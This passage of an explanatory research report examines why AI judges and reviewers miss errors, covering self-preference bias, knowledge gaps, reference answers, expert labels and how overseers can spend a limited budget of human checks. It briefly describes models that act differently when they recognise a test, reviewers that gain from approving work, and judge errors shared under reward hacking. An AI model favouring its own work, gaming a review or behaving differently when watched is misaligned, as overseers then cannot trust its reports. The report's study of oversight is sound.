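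Without a reference, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Knowing the correct answer to a question helped judges surprisingly little in marking others' answers to it. On MMLU Pro, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. When the judges had their own answers as references, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

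This is a problem for the question about the stranger's work. A judge that passes another model's error appears to have a knowledge gap, but many of these judges had the knowledge and failed to use it. Asking them to answer first made them use it, and this required only one extra answer and no outside source. The third premise therefore needs another exception, besides the one for errors that a reviewer happens to miss on one occasion.

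The premise held up for errors the judge could not have recognised. On MMLU Pro, using their own answers as references improved judges' marking only if they could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. They also warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a correct answer for not matching it. A wrong reference is more dangerous in self-review, because the same model writes and judges the answer. Its second answer may well repeat the first one's mistake, and the match then makes the mistake look correct.

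### When the reviewer ignores the reference

A correct reference from outside avoids that problem, but the reviewer may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For example, if the new reference named Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper, the judge was supposed to accept answers that named him and reject those that named the correct goalkeeper. Half of the answers matched the reference. The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

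| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a random false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and trusted its own knowledge would score close to zero. Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Scores dropped less when the false references were more plausible. GPT-4o, for example, fell only to 77.1% on SciQ.

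Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the random references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chances to revert to its own answer. Judges were also less likely to follow references on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem does not go away with larger models, and in some model families the larger models did worse. But GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one. The problem therefore looks small for a developer who uses a current reasoning model.

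These references were also false, and a judge is in some sense right to reject a false reference. To make up for a knowledge gap, a judge has to follow a true reference when its own belief is wrong. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and swapped in the judge's own answer as the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either. They take this as evidence that judges follow a reference that agrees with them. It also suggests that the judges followed the original reference about equally well, though it contradicted them. Perhaps they held these beliefs weakly, since models tend to be less sure of things they get wrong. A belief held with certainty, like Imran's about calendar days, would be a harder test.

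Somebody also has to supply the reference answers, which a strong agent can now do cheaply in some fields. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, using literature search and its own scripts, got 98% of the final answers right for less than $3 each. A developer could use such answers to check a weaker model's work, but there is no stronger model to supply answers for checking the strongest model's work.

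### What experts add, and what they cost

Some work has neither a test suite nor a reference answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge such work by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

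Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched that of a researcher from the opposite pair 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion raised agreement only on judgments the researcher felt strongly confident about, where it reached 68%. Baig and colleagues kept confident judgments with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label on 77% of these. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

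Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the labels 60% of the time. Most of the other models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the models' failure came from focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Judges were instructed not to do this, but the models did it anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Giving the models less information, by removing the question, raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This bias has nothing to do with authorship, reward or coordination, and it fits neither of the two causes in the first premise.

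A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts and the models both had too little to work with, since the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The objection has some merit, because Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort and might do better still with more time and sources.

Even these quick judgments took a lot of time. For every five questions, which produced 15 proposals, Baig and colleagues had four researchers each spend 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion. All 45 questions took 90 hours of skilled work and produced 92 usable labels, or about one label per hour.

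Experts have less of an advantage when the work can be tested. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert designed experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and used the results to plan the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best expert attempts to reach the same score, and cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average per run. The two benchmarks test different skills, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models judge best when they get feedback from something other than opinion. If so, human time is better spent on questions that experiments can't settle.

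People also have some of the same gaps in knowledge as models. When Findeis and colleagues asked three annotators to choose between the long factual answers, the annotators were right about 77% of the time when they picked a winner, slightly less often than the judges with search. Experts know more, but they learned much of it from the same papers that models trained on. TASTE measures agreement among experts, so if the field is wrong about which research will succeed, a model that has learned the same opinion will score well. At Imran's company, the manager who would check the refund code may be the person who told him that 30 days meant calendar days.

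### Estimating whether an anchor shares the error

An anchor is a set of outside scores used to measure the error that a panel of judges shares. Researchers usually assume that the anchor's own errors are unrelated to this shared error. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) instead proposes a way to estimate the correlation between them. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors that have scored the same items.

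The method treats each judge's score as the sum of the item's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and that judge's own random error. An anchor's score also contains the true quality, plus some unknown amount of the common error. Scores that share a component rise and fall together, so their covariances reveal the components:

- *K*, the covariance between two judges, is the variance of quality plus the variance of the common error.
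- *M*₁ and *M*₂, the covariances of each anchor with the judges' average score, are the variance of quality plus whatever error that anchor shares with the judges.
- *P*, the covariance between the two anchors, is the variance of quality plus a term that appears only if both anchors share the error.

Solving these equations gives:

variance of quality = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂)

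Suppose *K* is 6, *M*₁ is 4, *M*₂ is 5 and *P* is 4. The variance of quality is then (24 − 20) / (10 − 9) = 4, so the common error has a variance of 2. The first anchor's covariance with the judges equals the variance of quality, so its errors are uncorrelated with the common error. The second anchor's covariance with the judges is higher by 1. If the second anchor's errors have a variance of 2, their correlation with the common error is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5, which would give an overseer reason to distrust the second set of labels.

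Trusting one anchor can lead to large errors. In one of Sunkavalli's simulations, the second anchor's true correlation with the common error was 0.5. A method that assumed the first anchor was uncorrelated with that error estimated the 0.5 correctly when the assumption held, but gave an estimate of about zero when the first anchor's correlation was 0.6.

The estimate assumes that the judges share only one thing besides quality, a common error that affects them all equally. Nobody can fully test this assumption. If several judges share another error, perhaps from the same base model, the method will often make a contaminated anchor look cleaner than it is. An error that all the judges and all the anchors share equally is worse, because it is indistinguishable from quality. If every model and every expert reads "30 days" as calendar days, the method will count that reading as part of what makes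 an answer good.

Real judges have not met the assumption so far. Sunkavalli first checks whether all pairs of judges covary equally. Both real panels failed this check, one made up of three people who rated stories and the other of six language models from different providers. For the models, Sunkavalli built anchors with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Ignoring the failed check gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The method also cannot work when both judges and anchors give coarse marks, such as one to five. For now, an overseer has to rely on knowing where the labels came from, for example whether the experts read the contract or a model's summary of it.

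### Spending a small budget of human checks

Having people check everything is too expensive, so an overseer has to choose what they check. In an invented example, two AI reviewers have examined 1,000 patches, and the overseer has enough money for a person to check 100 of them. The example assumes that the person is always right.

| AI verdicts | Patches | Faulty patches |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 800 | 40 |
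| They disagree | 150 | 60 |
| Both reject | 50 | 45 |

The number of errors the person finds depends heavily on where they look.

| Where the 100 checks go | Faulty patches found, on average | Of these, patches that both reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all patches | 14.5 | 4 |
| Disagreements only | 40 | 0 |
| Joint approvals only | 5 | 5 |

Some human checks should go to patches that both reviewers approved, even though checking disagreements catches the most errors. An overseer who checks only disagreements will miss all 40 faults that both reviewers approved, and those faults will ship because no objection flagged them. Disagreements can often be handled without a person, by sending the patch back to the author or running more tests.

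Those checks should cover a random sample of the joint approvals. If the reviewers choose the approvals that look doubtful, they rely on the same knowledge that failed to reveal the error.

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If it contains 5 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%, or 13 to 90 faulty patches among the 800. If *n* random checks find no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the same confidence level. When the expert at Amazon rechecked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, the error rate could still have been as high as 3%, assuming those cases were a random sample.

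An overseer who splits the budget has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 80 checks of joint approvals find 4 faults (5%) and 20 checks of disagreements find 8 (40%). The raw rate is 12%, but disagreements are overrepresented in the sample. Applying each group's rate to all 800 joint approvals and 150 disagreements gives an estimated 100 faults in 950 patches, or 10.5%.

A plain random sample finds fewer shared errors, but a developer can later score a third reviewer on the same checked patches. A sample chosen because two particular reviewers agreed would distort any other reviewer's score. Random sampling is therefore better while the developer is still deciding which reviewers to use, and when the checks have to serve as ground truth for measuring why a reviewer fails.

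People make mistakes too. If a human checker wrongly faults 5% of sound patches, a sample of 100 joint approvals will produce about 5 false alarms, as many as there are real faults, and the estimate will roughly double. A second person should check each reported fault before it is counted, which adds about ten checks here. That person should judge the patch against the contract rather than rely on the first person's notes.

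## Finding out which failure dominates

The fourth premise of the matching argument is that an overseer can measure distorted judgment separately from knowledge gaps. Researchers have tried to do this in four ways, each with a different reason to doubt the result.

| What changes | What stays the same | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent author | The error and the text around it | The model might never make that error itself |
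| The real author | The question, and the fact that both answers are wrong | One wrong answer may be easier to see through |
| The judge | The answer | Judges differ in their beliefs as well as in authorship |
| The real author, among models of similar ability | The task, and the test that the program fails | The programs may fail for different reasons |

### Changing only the apparent author

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version it stood in the model's own reply, and the model continued writing from there. In the other it stood in the user's message, next to the question. The error could be as simple as stating that 1 + 1 is 3. A model corrected the error if it went on to reach the right answer. The comparison gives what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

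blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

At 0, the position of the error makes no difference. At 1, the model corrects none of the errors in its own reply.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before they answer, and it appeared on both hard mathematics problems and trivial questions. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message, so it clearly had the knowledge to fix them, but it corrected only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply.

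Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. This complicates the matching argument, because "Wait" contains no facts that could have closed a knowledge gap. It also leaves the error in the model's own reply, so it doesn't hide that the model wrote the error.

Tsui compared the internal activations of two small models when they processed an error as their own and as the user's, and used the average difference as a direction in which to push the activations. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B towards the state for a user's error raised its correction rate on school mathematics problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction. There seem to be at least two separate mechanisms, one that depends on whose turn the text belongs to and one that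 depends on whether anything prompts the model to reconsider. An overseer who sees a model miss its own errors therefore can't assume that authorship explains every miss.

Training data may explain both. In five common chat-training datasets, the typical example contained no words of correction such as "wait" or "however". When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples rich in corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. A small part of this drop is an artefact of the ratio, because the model also got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three test sets. But it corrected far more of the errors in its own replies, and on the school problems the share it corrected rose from 2% to 36%.

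Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot. The leading models now do this, so 64.5% is a poor estimate for them.

The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of authorship. A user's wrong answer invites a response, whereas a model partway through its own reply can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the text's position, and makes no claim about authorship itself. Khullar and colleagues' comparison is closer to real review because they asked for a rating in every format.

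### Comparing with an equally wrong answer

The baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* changes the real author, by putting another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own in a comparison with a better answer. Let *s* be the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer:

excess = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer)

Suppose the judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.40 and for the other model's wrong answer with probability 0.35. In the second case the judge has no answer of its own to favour, so 0.35 is the baseline rate at which it errs on such questions for other reasons. Only the remaining 0.05 could come from authorship.

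The researchers restrict the test to wrong answers because a judge's overall bias can hide the problem. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is the better one, *w* its average probability of voting for itself when its answer is worse, and *r* the same probability when its answer is better. Then:

bias = (1 − *a*)*w* − *a*(1 − *r*)

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly votes for its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly votes against it. If *a* is 0.7, *w* is 0.35 and *r* is 0.85, both terms equal 0.105 and the bias is zero. The judge looks fair on average, even though it votes for its own answer in 35% of the cases where that answer is worse.

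Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 models on nine datasets, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

They attribute the 89.6% to uncertain judges because judges were about as undecided when their own answer was in the pair as when it was not. But a judge that firmly believed the same mistake would also vote for the two wrong answers equally often, so "uncertainty" here has to include confident misunderstandings like Imran's.

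Individual judges also differ widely from the average. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the baseline removed 98.8% of the self-preference on average, but this average includes Llama-3.2-3B, which favoured other models' wrong answers over its own by 5.1 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-72B, which still favoured its own by 20 points (on only 20 questions). On a general knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior news summaries about 18 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. An overseer should therefore measure the specific reviewer and not assume that 89.6% applies to it.

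One wrong answer can also be much more obviously wrong than another, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise. This version is closer to the question about the stranger's work, because the judge evaluates its own mistake in somebody else's words.

A judge that votes at random could look impartial, so a further safeguard is to check that the judge can tell good work from bad. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first give each judge 100 pairs of answers that differ clearly in quality, and exclude any judge that picks the better answer less than 80% of the time. The remaining judges compare answers of roughly equal quality, and the researchers subtract a baseline taken from pairs that do not include the judge's own work.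 Several of the judges that were best at recognising quality still strongly favoured their own answers. But the quality scores came from two other models, so any preference those models share would count as quality.

### Why these two results seem to disagree

The blind spot Tsui measured suggests that distortion causes most missed errors, while the baseline of equally wrong answers suggests that distortion causes about a tenth of self-preference. The contrast is just as sharp for Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested. Its blind spot on the school problems was 97%, but on the competition problems it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own by 4.7 points.

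Much of the conflict comes from the choice of errors. Tsui's main test gave models errors they had not made themselves, and they could recognise most of them. The blind spot measure also excludes any error that a model fails to correct when it appears in the user's message. By contrast, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses only questions that the judge itself got wrong, where it is most likely to lack knowledge.

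On the hardest of Tsui's three test sets, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own reply, for a blind spot of 89%. But it missed 98 of every 100 errors in its own reply, and moving those errors to the user's message would have recovered only 16 of them. Position therefore accounted for about 16% of the misses, and the model would have missed the other 84% in either place.

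Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them in the user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These figures are close to the 10.4% in the other study, but this may be partly a coincidence, because Tsui's figures are shares of missed errors and the other is a share of self-preference. Tsui's figures are also minimums, since the models might have caught more if someone had asked them to check.

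The studies also differ in what the model could tell about authorship. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the judge saw both answers as material to compare, and neither appeared in the judge's own reply. This setup removed a cue that raised ratings in Khullar and colleagues' tests, so the 10.4% figure measures the preference that remains after partial blinding. A model may be considerably more biased when it reviews work it wrote earlier in the same session.

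To find out why a model fails to flag its own errors, a developer should test it on errors it actually made, starting from the session in which it would normally review them.

### Comparing a judge with outside judges

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which eight models ranked one another's answers, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

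*D* = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the outside judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, *D* is 2. *D* averaged 1.22 across all 620 questions from doctors, and every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did.

Because *D* compares rankings of the same answer, a model that writes good answers isn't counted as biased just for ranking them highly. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the outside judges also tended to rank its answers first, and its *D* was only 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but this was still 0.32 positions higher than the outside judges placed them.

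Ranks are also more reliable than scores here. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the outside judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Its low scores apparently reflect strict marking in general rather than harshness toward its own work.

However, *D* combines the two causes that an overseer wants to separate. If a model wrongly believes that a drug is safe, it will recommend the drug and then rank that answer highly, as it would any other answer that recommended the drug. Physicians have not finished checking the answers, so for some of the differences, the model that wrote the answer may have been right and the other judges wrong.

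Weak evidence suggests that gaps in medical knowledge are not the main cause. *D* ranged from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a difference that chance could explain, but from 0.32 to 2.94 between judges. Gaps in particular areas of medicine should have produced clearer differences between specialties. The judges may instead have general preferences about style or evidence that their own answers satisfy. If so, they would equally favor another author's answers written in the same way.

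### Matching ability and the failed test

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used programming problems with 5,685 tests. A judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass a given test, and running the program showed whether the judge was right. The researchers then divided the judge's false-pass rate on its own programs by its average false-pass rate on programs from unrelated models.

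GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly predicted a pass on 128 of them (38%). It made the same mistake on only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, so the ratio was about 20.

Many of those models were much weaker than GPT-5, and weak programs tend to fail in obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards one strong model at a time, using only tests that both programs failed.

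| Compared with | Ratio on all failed tests | Ratio on tests both failed | 95% interval for tests both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.1–12.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.5 | 7.1 | 3.9–23.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.1 | 12.3 | 6.5–39.0 |

Self-preference shrinks when the models are more alike but remains large. The intervals are wide because each is based on fewer than 250 tests. GPT-5 was also an extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall ratio of 1.8, and Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 0.8, which showed no significant self-preference.

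Pombal and colleagues conclude that differences in ability can't fully explain the preference. This seems right, but the part that ability doesn't explain may not come from distorted judgment. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. If GPT-5's program fails because GPT-5 misread the problem, it will probably misread the problem again as a judge. Claude's program may fail the same test because of a slip that GPT-5 can see. Imran would look equally biased if his refund code failed a test because of the working days and a colleague's code failed it because of a typing error.

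Two other results support this explanation. GPT-5 passed failing programs written by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those written by unrelated models. When five judges from different developers voted, with GPT-5 as only one of them, the majority still passed GPT-5's failing programs about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Some of GPT-5's errors must therefore be hard for other judges to see as well.

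There is also evidence that recognition plays a part. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models which programs they had written. The ratio was 1.88 for a model's own programs that it identified as its own, and 0.72 for those it failed to identify. But when a program follows the approach a model would have chosen, the model can identify it more easily and is also more likely to think it correct. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show GPT-5 the same faulty program twice, once as its own work and once as someone else's.

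### A worked example with 200 errors

Suppose a developer collects 200 errors that tests or experts have confirmed in a model's work. The model catches 70 when it reviews the work in the original session. It catches 100 in a new session where it isn't told that it wrote the work, and 170 when the new session also includes reference answers.

The model missed 130 errors in its original session. Hiding authorship recovered 30 of them (23%), so those misses seem to come from distorted judgment. The references recovered another 70 (54%), which seem to come from gaps in knowledge. The remaining 30 are unexplained.

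The developer could just as well have added the references first. Suppose the model catches 150 errors in its original session when it has the references. Adding the references then recovers 80 errors, and hiding authorship afterwards recovers only 20 more. The number of errors that seem to be due to distortion has fallen from 30 to 20, even though the reviewer and the errors are the same.

| | Without references | With references |
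|---|---|---|
| Original session | 70 | 150 |
| Authorship hidden | 100 | 170 |

The difference comes from 10 errors that either remedy would catch, so whichever one the developer tries first gets the credit for them. In Ruth's loop, for example, either a stranger's name on the patch or a note of the expected output would be enough for her to notice the missing item.

Remedies can also depend on each other. If the model caught only 120 errors when given references in its original session, the references alone would recover 50 errors and hiding authorship alone would recover 30. Together they would still recover 100, so 20 errors would require both. This could happen if the model dismissed any reference that contradicted its own answer, but accepted the reference when the answer seemed to be someone else's.

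The way to avoid an arbitrary order is to run all four combinations on the same errors, in what statisticians call a two-by-two design. The totals in the table then show how far the remedies overlap:

170 − 100 − 150 + 70 = −10

This is the number of errors that need both remedies minus the number that either alone would recover. The same difference can come from different pairs of numbers (−10 could be 0 minus 10 or 5 minus 15), so the developer should record which errors the model caught in each condition. In the simplest case, no error needs both remedies. Of the 130 errors, only hiding authorship recovers 20, only references recover 70, either recovers 10, and neither recovers 30.

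### Errors that fit neither cause

Not all of the 70 errors that only references recover are knowledge gaps. A reviewer may have the knowledge but not use it, as with Lin and colleagues' judges and the models that Tsui prompted with "Wait". The developer can test for this by having the model answer each question itself before reviewing. If this recovers 25 of the 70, only 45 needed outside information.

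Chance also moves errors between the categories. Hiding authorship might recover 40 errors but lose 10 that the model had caught the first time, for a net gain of 30. As a control, the developer needs to repeat the original review unchanged. If the repeat gains 10 and loses 10, chance can explain about 10 of the 40 recoveries. The net gain of 30 is still real, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43. The overlap of 10 is much less certain because it depends on four counts that each vary. With 200 errors, the developer would probably have to run each condition several times to establish any overlap.

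Research on human forecasting treats this kind of variation as a separate cause of error. The BIN model, which Ville Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, divides forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction. Information is the part of a forecast that tracks what will happen, and noise is variation unrelated to what will happen. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community and found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

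The first premise of the matching argument does not account for noise. If repeating the review with both remedies catches 12 of the 30 unexplained errors, neither distortion nor a lack of knowledge explains why the reviewer missed those 12.

Bias and information in the BIN model do not correspond exactly to distorted judgment and knowledge gaps, however, because the model classifies errors by their statistical pattern, while the matching argument classifies them by what would have prevented them. Imran always counts calendar days because of a knowledge gap, but a statistician who looked only at his verdicts on refund code would see a consistent lean and call it bias. To choose a remedy, an overseer needs to know what would have prevented the error, and can find out only by changing the conditions of the review.

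The two-by-two design also doesn't test incentives. If the reviewer gains from approving work in all four conditions, its leniency will appear among the unexplained errors or lower every count. Testing each condition with and without that gain would double the number of conditions to eight.

### Which errors enter the test

The example assumes a list of errors that the model made itself. Planting errors from elsewhere is easier but can understate how much authorship distorts a review, because Khullar and colleagues found stronger bias when a judge had written the work it was reviewing.

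Planted errors can also make distortion seem a more common cause of misses than it is. Few of them fall into knowledge gaps, so most misses will look like distortion, as they did in Tsui's main test. A developer can avoid both problems by using errors from past work.

Those errors are not a random sample either, since somebody had to notice them. If the list comes from failed tests and user complaints, it will contain too few of the errors that both tests and users tend to miss. The true share of knowledge gaps could then be larger than their share of the 200 errors. Random human checks of approved work would make the list more representative.

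The reviewer may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as some of the models that Højmark and colleagues describe do. A reviewer that becomes stricter in every condition will catch more errors in its original session, which leaves fewer for blinding to recover and makes distortion look rare. Replaying recorded sessions from ordinary work, instead of using invented cases, should make the test harder to recognise. Replaying also lets the developer start all four conditions from the same point in the same session.

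### Errors that every judge shares

It would be much cheaper to diagnose reviewers from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot work for an error common to all of them. They treat each judge's score as the true quality of the work plus that judge's error. Now add some amount *h* to the quality and subtract *h* from every judge's error:

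score = quality + error = (quality + *h*) + (error − *h*)

Suppose three reviewers give a patch 7, 8 and 9. Its true quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 5, with errors of 2, 3 and 4. The scores have the same average and spread in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish a good patch from a bad one that all three reviewers overrate.

Disagreement between reviewers therefore measures only the errors they do not share. The proof allows exceptions when the overseer has other information about the answers, as in the consistency check by Gorbett and colleagues.

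Otherwise the overseer needs an outside measure of quality, and a single imperfect one can mislead. Suppose an expert scores the patches, and the overseer estimates each reviewer's error by subtracting the expert's score. Whenever the expert is wrong, the subtraction puts the same mistake into every reviewer's estimated error. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes by the expert then look exactly like an error the reviewers share. Reviewers whose errors are unrelated could therefore seem to have a large knowledge gap.

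A second outside measure solves this if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's and to the reviewers'. The overseer estimates the reviewers' errors once with each measure and calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The measures' mistakes cancel out, leaving the reviewers' errors. This works best when the two measures come from very different sources, such as a test run and an expert.

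Good outside measures are hard to find where overseers need them most. When Afrin and Shihab used two models as outside measures, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended requests, but Afrin and Shihab could not tell which from the scores. Even in mathematics, where they could check answers exactly, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for their method to give a useful limit on the reviewers' error. They estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs.

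## Choosing a remedy when the causes mix

Ruth and Imran each have one problem, so choosing their remedies is easy. Other reviewers have several problems at once, or one that seems to fit neither cause. These cases test the matching argument's first premise, that every missed error comes from distorted judgment or a shared knowledge gap. They also test the fifth premise, because measuring the causes wastes money if one remedy treats them all.

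### A judge that likes familiar text

A model might favour its own work only because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so it is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the main cause of self-preference. They used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

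The researchers then tested six open models. Most favoured the less surprising answer, meaning the one with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six favoured an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. However, the researchers left GPT-4, the most biased judge, out of this test because they could not obtain its perplexities.

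Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues tested nine open judges, sorting the outputs into four groups by perplexity. Even in the most familiar group, judges wrongly passed their own programs 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. For medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03. The groups were broad, so a judge's own text may still have been the most familiar in its group.

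*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in English and other languages. The judge's preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, and it still tended to prefer English over Chinese after controlling for that difference.

Chae and colleagues also argue that familiarity cannot explain why a label alone changes a judge's scores. Their results for unlabelled selections are less informative about familiar wording, because the sentences were ready-made.

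A reviewer may pass a faulty patch because it is written in the reviewer's usual style. It would also pass a stranger's patch in that style, so asking whether it would catch the bug in a stranger's work would wrongly suggest a knowledge gap. If it catches the same bug in an unfamiliar style, it knew enough to find the bug, and the style distorted its judgment. Restyling the code might then help, but removing the author's name would not.

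The first premise covers this if distorted judgment includes any effect of presentation, but the overseer then has to vary the style as well as the author. Wataoka and colleagues suggest another possibility, that unfamiliar text often concerns subjects the judge understands poorly. If so, part of the preference for familiar text arises because the judge doesn't know the subject well, and restyling the text will not remove that part.

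### Belief, uncertainty and lapses

A judge that favours the answer it believes is correct, as Mahbub and Feng's judges may have done after paraphrasing, is an easier case. Like Imran, it lacks knowledge and needs a trusted source. But if Imran read the contract and then rejected a stranger's code while still defending his own, he would also need blinding.

A judge can both lack the knowledge to decide and favor its own answers. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and has no idea which answer is right. Its own answer is wrong in every pair, but it uses authorship as a tie-breaker and chooses its own 70 times. With authorship hidden, it guesses and is still wrong about 50 times. With a reliable reference answer, it might be wrong 5 times. Blinding prevents about 20 errors and the reference prevents 65, probably including most of the same 20, since the judge relied on authorship only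 because it didn't know which answer was right.

| Why the reviewer passes the error | Would it pass a stranger's identical error? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It likes the familiar style | Yes, in the same style | A different style |
| It believes the false claim | Yes | A trusted source |
| It is unsure and favours its own answer | About half the time | A trusted source, or sometimes blinding |
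| It overlooks something it knows | Sometimes | Another look, or a prompt to use what it knows |

The last row needs a third category, which could be called lapses, where nothing biases the verdict but the reviewer fails to use what it knows. Repeating the review can catch a lapse but does little for an unsure reviewer, whose guesses will vary between runs without becoming more accurate. The first premise should therefore allow for three causes, more than one of which can contribute to the same error.

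### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have long argued about whether diagnostic errors come mainly from biased reasoning or missing knowledge. In 2017, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argued that knowledge deficits were the primary cause and that teaching doctors about biases had not worked. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, disagreed, citing an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts. Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of the cases, and 73% of these, or about 15% of all cases, involved an identifiable lapse in reasoning. Only 3% of all cases involved a knowledge deficit.

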